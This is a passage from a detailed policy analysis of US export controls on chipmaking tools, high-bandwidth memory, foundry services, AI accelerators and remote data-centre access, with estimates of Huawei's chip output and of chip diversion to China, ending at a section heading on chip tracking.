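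In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some foreign-made goods, to cover more chipmaking machines. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and marked 16 organisations "Footnote 5". A foreign company needs a licence to supply listed machines if it knows that one of these 16 is a party to the sale, or that the machine will go into equipment they produce or order. But BIS exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, the rule is therefore mostly a threat, since Washington could end the exemption.

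### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would set a timetable for that threat. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself. The bill covers immersion scanners more broadly than current Dutch rules do. Repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese fabs would need licences, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy.

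By early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Its sponsors expected to succeed. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop it.

A servicing ban would probably affect Chinese fabs sooner than a sales ban. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. That estimate assumes Chinese engineers can't learn to maintain the machines themselves. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and use what it learns to build its own.

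ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban would cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue, or nearly €5 billion a year at the 2025 level. ASML's service revenue from China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Dassen's figure is presumably higher because customers would stop buying machines that nobody could maintain. A ban would also hurt industries outside AI, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more.

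### Limits on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to US export controls. It covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that all HBM then in production exceeded. Through the foreign direct product rule, the control applies to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron.

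The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to memory sold separately. HBM inside an accelerator counts as part of that chip, so its export depends on the rules for accelerators. When the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, it also let China receive the HBM3E in those chips, which China could not buy separately. McGuire points out this difference in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

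Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before the control took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight such stacks, so these would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses. The control therefore did little to limit Huawei's production in 2025.

### The foundry rule

A Chinese designer that can't get enough chips from SMIC can try to order from TSMC, openly or through a front company. BIS issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, after dies TSMC had made for Sophgo were found to match Huawei's. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes at "16/14 nm or below" is a restricted data-centre chip unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

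JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists the ways to overcome that presumption. An "approved" or "authorised" designer can attest that the chip's performance is below the controlled level. The foundry can also package the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verify the number of transistors, or an approved packaging company can verify it. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors, more than a phone processor usually has but far fewer than the H100's 80 billion.

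Approved designers are on a BIS list of companies that it considers unlikely to divert chips. The list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese companies. Authorised designers are not on the list but are headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies. Foundries have to run extra checks and report on these customers, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

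Counting transistors is useful because a foundry can estimate the number from a die's area and manufacturing process without relying on the customer's description. But a transistor limit applies to one chip at a time, so a designer could still build a large system from many chips that each stay below it.

In November 2026, BIS withdrew the transistor-count routes for many designers, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. The change applies to designers that are based or have a parent company in China or another country of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now generally have to be approved or authorised. National Law Review describes a second provision, under which a foundry or packager needs a licence to send a restricted advanced chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

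This second provision also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli companies can't qualify as authorised because Israel is outside the eligible groups, and expects immediate disruption for those not already approved. If an Israeli start-up ordered a restricted accelerator from TSMC without BIS approval, TSMC would need a licence even to ship the chip to a customer in Europe. Nvidia's engineers in Israel should be less affected, since Nvidia is an approved designer.

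TSMC responded within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said the company had halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless customers obtained American licences. Chinese designers could generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips if the chips used neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Another source said that some Chinese AI designers had been able to use TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. If that source is right, the foundry controls had been much looser than they appeared, though Reuters could not verify how those chips had been made.

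The same report describes closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. These checks give TSMC information that would have been useful in the Sophgo case, but they also slow harmless orders. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was holding shipments, including chips for phones and cars, to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them.

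### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei is the most detailed estimate of what Chinese companies can produce under these controls. SMIC's best process in mass production has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 per cent, because without EUV each further increase takes more exposures and costs more.

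Huawei also has to allow for low yields. Hindustan Times puts the yield of advanced chips made on DUV machines at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent. If 40 per cent of the Ascend 950's roughly 400 mm² dies are free of defects, the yield formula used for TSMC's wafers implies 0.23 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 22 per cent of the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² dies would be free of defects. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller in its newer chip.

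Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. It bases the Huawei figure on the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below divides Epoch AI's total among the chips, counting each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100-equivalents and each 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
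|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's output is just under 4 per cent of that. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges allow for 6 per cent at most.

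The stockpile calculation shows how the method works. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them. The chips Huawei had already made contained 97 million gigabytes. Since only 80 per cent of packages work, making them used up more than that:

memory left = 208 million × 0.8 − 97 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ 45 million gigabytes

910Cs it can supply = 45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 ≈ 280,000.

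Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips for HBM smuggled in 2025, which gives the 430,000 in the table.

The result depends most on how much HBM Huawei is assumed to get. If Huawei received 90 per cent of the stockpile, the calculation would give 410,000 chips instead of 280,000. The estimate of smuggled HBM is even weaker, as Epoch AI derives it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative. But even without any smuggled memory, Huawei's output would still be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

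The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, because in late October 2026 CXMT was reportedly only about to start limited HBM3E production. CXMT may have supplied an older type of HBM. If CXMT and XMC supplied nothing in 2026, however, Huawei's share would fall to about 3.3 per cent.

The method also assumes that SMIC can make enough processor dies, which seems reasonable. With two dies per chip, a 40 per cent yield and a fifth of packages failing, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 50,000 wafers, or roughly 4,000 a month. Analysts generally put SMIC's 7 nm capacity in the tens of thousands of wafers a month, although phone processors use part of it.

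If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This estimate, from Epoch AI, relies on a forecast that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of that HBM will fall from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese designers compete for it. If CXMT made twice as much HBM as expected, Huawei's output would roughly double, to 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

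More memory would not close the gap, because Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, which together put it nearly 200 times ahead. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11-fold, but its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, leaving it about 100 times ahead overall. The gap is smaller in total memory bandwidth, where Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

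McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 by a different method. He assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, well above Epoch AI's estimate, and still put its output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Both studies rely on the companies' published plans for future chips, so they are not fully independent.

The limits on Huawei's transistor density and memory supply are better evidence of the controls' effect than either comparison with Nvidia, because they come directly from machines and parts Huawei can't legally buy. The comparisons don't measure the effect of the controls alone, since Huawei might have been far behind Nvidia without them. AMD can use TSMC and buy HBM freely, yet in the last quarter of 2025 it sold less than 8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

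### Foreign parts and Chinese substitutes

Huawei's past output depended heavily on foreign components. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei made about 300,000 single-die Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 dual-die 910Cs from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Allowing for packaging losses, these chips needed about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have supplied them all. A teardown of the 910C found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory.

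These leaks, which some critics take as evidence that the controls don't work, also mean that Huawei's output in 2025 overstates what China can make by itself. Foreign HBM still accounts for 43 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The stockpile should run out that year, so production in 2027 will be a better test of Chinese suppliers.

China's own lithography programme has produced working machines but, as far as outsiders know, no advanced chips in volume. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from a Shanghai start-up. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. A production machine also requires precise mirrors and years of work on reliability. Epoch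 AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to affect SMIC's output before 2030.

Dassen argues that tighter controls would make China develop its own machines faster. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Fabs that fear losing their foreign suppliers have a strong reason to try local machines, and local toolmakers need those trials to improve.

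John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, thinks China would try to replace ASML anyway. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened without controls. Bernstein's figure also covers every kind of tool, including many that are much easier to copy than a scanner. The controls have probably sped up Chinese toolmaking somewhat, but seven years after the Dutch blocked the first EUV sale, China still has no replacement in production. In that time, the lack of EUV limited the number and quality of the chips SMIC could make.

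### Lithography, foundry service and HBM compared

The six questions for judging a control point give different answers for the three inputs:

| Question | Lithography | Foundry service | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated? | ASML alone sells EUV; Nikon also sells immersion scanners | TSMC leads; Samsung and Intel are alternatives | Three makers |
| Time to replace | EUV probably after 2030; immersion perhaps sooner | SMIC already offers a weaker service | A few years, depending on CXMT |
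| Seen and counted? | Yes, machine by machine | Wafers yes; the real customer not always | Makers' sales yes; resales poorly |
| Whose law? | Netherlands and Japan; US through its technology | Taiwan and South Korea; US through its technology | South Korea, Japan and Taiwan; US through its technology |
| Can it separate uses? | Poorly | Partly, by designer and chip size | Well |
| Cost to allies | High for ASML, with a risk of Chinese retaliation | Delays for many designers | Low while HBM is scarce |

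Controls on EUV scanners can limit China's own chip production for longer than any other control. Controls on DUV machines are much weaker because Chinese fabs already have hundreds of them and mostly use them to make chips unrelated to AI. Stopping maintenance of these machines could reduce output within two years, but the Netherlands opposes this, and Chinese engineers would have a strong incentive to learn to maintain them. ASML also risks punishment from both sides. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

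Foundry controls can take effect in days, as TSMC's response in November 2026 showed. They work well against designers who need TSMC's transistor density, but Chinese companies can still use SMIC if it has capacity for them. The main weakness of these controls is that, although TSMC can count every wafer it makes, a front company can hide who will use the chips. The rule therefore now relies on lists of trusted designers, which makes deception harder but disadvantages legitimate newcomers who have no record with BIS.

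HBM is the easiest of the three to restrict without harming other industries, because nearly all of it goes into AI chips and the makers can sell whatever China doesn't buy. But the stacks are small, valuable and easy to resell. In principle, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can trace their direct sales, but officials also need records from distributors and packagers to learn which accelerators use the memory. CXMT's progress will limit how long the control remains useful. Once Chinese HBM is plentiful, the density of SMIC's processors will limit Huawei more than memory supply will.

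## Controlling chip sales and remote use

Controls on lithography and memory limit the accelerators that Chinese companies can make. The US government needs other rules for finished accelerators from Nvidia and its American competitors, because a Chinese developer could otherwise buy them or rent them in another country. The rules on buying date from 2022, but there was no clear rule on renting until November 2026.

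### Which chips need a licence

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip that combined a rating of at least 4,800 TPP with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links and added a limit on

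performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres.

The density limit keeps a buyer from getting the same computing power out of many small chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was an H100 die with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one licence requirement began. Its density, which is TPP divided by the die's area of 814 mm², was 2.9, just under another limit of 3.2. The rules did not restrict memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100, so it was still good for running models.

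Washington required a licence for the H20 too in April 2025, then let sales resume that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips below 21,000 TPP with less than 6.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, with about 15,800 TPP and 4.8 terabytes a second, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

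The new policy, set out in the Federal Register (2026), requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the product, that making more for China won't take foundry capacity from American buyers of similar or better chips, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.

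Few chips have shipped under this policy. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether China would let them in. Exports were still minimal in July. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators, so a US licence may not lead to a sale.

### The Diffusion Rule

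In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world but exempted many buyers, depending on their country.

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the three groups of countries. Companies from 18 allies faced no limit on chips. Exports to Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could double by making security commitments to Washington. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, were exempt. Mondaq reports that large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build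 in many countries if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the easiest part of the chain to copy. BIS has since abandoned the control on weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the head of BIS told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule until the agency could formally repeal it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and American partners and allies. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, but never enforced it.

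Later licences show how tight the Diffusion Rule's country allocations would have been. Washington authorised 35,000 GB300s for the Emirati company G42. If each counts as one GPU rated at 54,000 TPP, they total 1.9 billion TPP, or 2.4 times the default allocation for an entire country. The rule would have slowed data-centre growth in the Gulf and South-East Asia regardless of who used the data centres, while its replacement focuses on who the user is.

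### Renting before November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't import H100s could rent them in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the first controls.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the chips are going. The rule left unclear whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military or weapons use, Mondaq reports. A red flag obliges the seller to ask questions but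 does not prohibit the sale.

### The data-centre licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects public comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

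Its main provision requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre, even one in a closely allied country, that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 arms-embargoed countries. China matters most for AI, but the list also includes Russia, Iran and Cambodia.

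BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese customer's rental is not automatically forbidden. The requirement applies to hardware that moves to or within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia.

**Linked sites.** BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", even if they are linked only digitally. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between them.

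The wording is somewhat unclear about whose use counts. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests that BIS adds up the access of all such tenants. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. Katten, however, advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group.

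**Changes of use.** The duty continues after delivery. If an operator in Johor buys 5,000 H100s for Malaysian customers and two years later wants to rent 2,000 of them to a company from Shanghai, it needs authorisation. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips don't move. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. American cloud companies have no exemption for the data centres they run abroad.

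A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must also tell the buyer that a later change of use would need authorisation.

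The checks extend to the customers' own customers. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Read literally, the rule could cover a French developer that uses a Norwegian data centre to sell a chatbot service in China, if enough computing power is involved. Few operators know their tenants' products and customers in that much detail.

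Computing power used only for recommendation systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that chooses which videos a user sees next could qualify, but one that generates text, images or software could not. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because both run on the same chips. Katten points out that the explanatory text contradicts the regulation's exemption by saying that data centres already serving recommendation systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

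### What 12 million TPP can train

Since an H100 has a rating of about 15,830 TPP, the threshold equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a similar figure of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so 758 of them perform

758 × 3.08 × 10²¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

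The table compares this with two frontier training runs, using Epoch AI's estimates of their compute.

| Model | Training compute | Time needed on 758 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 6,500 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 53 years | 162,000 |

A developer that stays below the threshold cannot train anything close to a frontier model in a reasonable time, but it could still train a good one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so 758 H100s would need about five months for the same run, ignoring differences in the links between chips. The experiments before that run would take additional time.

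It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A B300 counts as 54,000 TPP because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic, so 222 of them reach it. Three full racks of 72 chips fall just below the limit, and four racks exceed it. In 8-bit arithmetic, 222 B300s are only as fast as about 560 H100s, which would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days on the same assumptions. As chips get better at 4-bit arithmetic, a fixed TPP limit will allow less conventional training.

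The known rentals in South-East Asia would easily have exceeded the limit. The company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia had rented about 2,400 GPUs. If those were H100s, they totalled 38 million TPP, over three times the limit. A company can rent less than 12 million TPP at each of several unlinked sites without triggering this provision. It could use those sites to answer users' requests or run separate experiments. To use them together for one large training run, it would have to connect them, and BIS would then probably count them together.

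WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as high as the new threshold. However, the old exemption applied to what one buyer received each year, which could add up to a much larger stock over time. The new threshold applies to the total computing power that restricted companies can use, so the two limits aren't directly comparable.

### The 50 per cent test

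BIS believes that some rentals needed a licence even before November 2026. In its view, chips have been "for" a Chinese company since 2023 if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or if it was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre's capacity. "Primary" means more than half of the total. This older control has no minimum size, so a single Chinese tenant can bring a data centre under either control, both or neither:

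| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Licence needed under |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | Neither control |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | The new control |
| 1,000 | 600 | The 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Both controls |

BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, but Katten reports that direct sales to restricted companies still face a presumption of denial, with a limited exception for lower-performance chips going to China or Macau. A small data centre built mainly for a Chinese tenant may therefore have a worse chance of approval than a large one that rents a tenth of its chips to the same company.

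### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Before the new rule, exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted than in most countries. For these five, the requirement applies whatever the chips are for, so it covers a Brazilian bank that wants GPUs to detect fraud, even if the bank has no Chinese customers. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the destination country enforces its own export controls and how closely that country works with BIS.

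Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, each report must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Over time, the reports will give BIS a list of the chips that American cloud companies bring into Johor or São Paulo. They won't show who rents the chips afterwards, because they only record deliveries.

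The difference in treatment may matter more to the five countries than the paperwork. Microsoft can expand in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply and wait. Both still need a data-centre licence if they rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

The list can grow. BIS warns that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. The warning gives a host government a reason to monitor its data centres itself.

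The United Arab Emirates is treated separately. Holland & Knight reports that chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. This exception is probably a more important change than the licence requirement, since Microsoft and G42 already needed licences for the UAE. It continues the approach of the earlier Gulf deals, in which the US government decided company by company who could have chips.

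### Data centres that already have Chinese tenants

An operator already renting more than the threshold to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it must stop or "face future export restrictions". Chips already in transit when the rule took effect could be delivered under the old terms within 30 days.

The 90-day provision works mainly by threatening an operator's future chip supply. BIS can't switch off a server in Johor, but the operator will want new chips every year or two, and nearly all the good ones are subject to American law. An operator that plans to expand therefore has a strong reason to comply. One that plans only to run its current chips until they wear out has much less to lose from a ban on new ones, though it could still face penalties if BIS proved a violation.

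It is also unclear which contracts qualify for the extra time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises companies to estimate how much revenue they could lose and prepare for interruptions. BIS would have to review these applications within three months, along with the first applications from the five newly listed countries.

### How many chips have reached China anyway

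Epoch AI's median estimate is that buyers had diverted 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is 3.3 per cent of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then, with a range of 1.5 to 8 per cent. Diverted chips were a much larger share of the computing power in China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 1 million H100-equivalents without them, so on the median estimate about two-fifths of the computing power in China came from diversion. The median estimate also equals three-quarters of the computing power Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

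Other estimates are lower but cover less. The Center for a New American Security put the number of chips diverted in 2024 at 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. It gave a price of a little under half a million dollars for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, so $1 billion would buy about 16,000 GPUs, or 40,000 H100-equivalents. Four such quarters would make 160,000, and adding 140,000 for 2024 gives 300,000, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The true total is probably higher, because the newspaper's figure was a minimum and the sum leaves out 2022 and 2023.

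The $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade provides a partial check on Epoch AI's median estimate. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at $20,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent, it would represent 80,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, at most a quarter of that estimate. Some of the gap may reflect legitimate trade, because customs officials generally record imports by country of origin. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore.

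Court cases prove that diversion happens, but they account for little of the estimated total. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server manufacturer Supermicro, which was not itself a defendant, over sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in South-East Asia. Even if all the servers in these cases had reached China, they would amount to 75,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents at the prices above.

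The low number of cases could mean that the estimates are too high or that the authorities detect only a small part of the trade. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but the later guilty pleas contradict this. The cases don't show how large the trade is. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, which fairly reflects how uncertain outsiders are.

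The new rule could either reduce or increase diversion. Licences for the five countries and closer checks on buyers should make it harder. But a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips legally has more reason to obtain them illegally, and it can't easily turn to Huawei, whose output is small and already in demand.

### Burden, enforcement and legal doubts

Foreign operators complain that an American agency is making them investigate their tenants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need. A data centre in Norway with no Chinese customers needs no licence, but it still has to show its suppliers that it has none and keep checking as the ownership of its tenants changes.

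Katten replies that projects in places such as Europe can go on buying American chips for ordinary customers. The rule is therefore much less restrictive for most countries than the Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips even for buyers with no connection to China. It most burdens Malaysia and its neighbours, where data centres grew partly because of Chinese demand. Their governments did not choose the policy, and Washington will need their help to enforce it.

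BIS may not have enough people for the job. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that the agency had a single export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia, a region with hundreds of data centres. The rule partly compensates by shifting work to suppliers. Nvidia and the large server manufacturers have far more staff than BIS, and they risk prosecution if they ignore warning signs. This works best for honest companies that might otherwise be careless. A supplier that intends to deceive BIS can file false records, and detecting them still requires a site visit.

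Some government agencies may also have doubts about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. If so, the bureau may be unenthusiastic about the rule it has to enforce.

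BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control goods, software and technology, but WilmerHale questions whether that includes a service that a foreign company performs on chips it already owns. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over cloud services, and this suggests that BIS thought it needed that power. Congress had not passed the bill.

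The agency's best answer is that it still regulates the chips. Its regulations have long defined a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and taking on a new tenant can be described as both. The argument is strongest when an operator switches chips from permitted customers to restricted ones. It is weaker for data centres that served Chinese tenants from the start, because the chips' use has not changed. WilmerHale finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition those operators would break by continuing to serve these tenants after 90 days.

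The sharpest dispute is over whether BIS's 2023 control already covered data centres whose main user was a Chinese company. BIS maintains that it always did, and urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review accuses it of making a ban retroactive. In BIS's favour, the 2023 wording was "for an entity" rather than "to an entity", which must cover some cases in which the chips go to somebody else, such as when a company arranges for an intermediary to buy chips on its behalf.

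A tenant that rents most of a building is a harder case, since companies could point to BIS's own advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that BIS's May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had if they otherwise followed the rules. An operator that relied on that guidance in June could learn in November that BIS considered the original shipment illegal. If it reports itself, it admits to a violation that a court might not recognise, but if it stays silent, it risks a heavier penalty and the loss of future chips.

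## Counting chips and inspecting data centres

BIS now makes suppliers ask who uses their chips, but it has no complete list of where the world's accelerators are. Such a list would be useful even to a government that did not restrict who could buy chips. It would show how large a training run each company or country could attempt and let the parties to an AI agreement check each other's compliance.

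Most published schemes focus on tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few plants make AI chips, secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several buildings.

### From the factory to the training run

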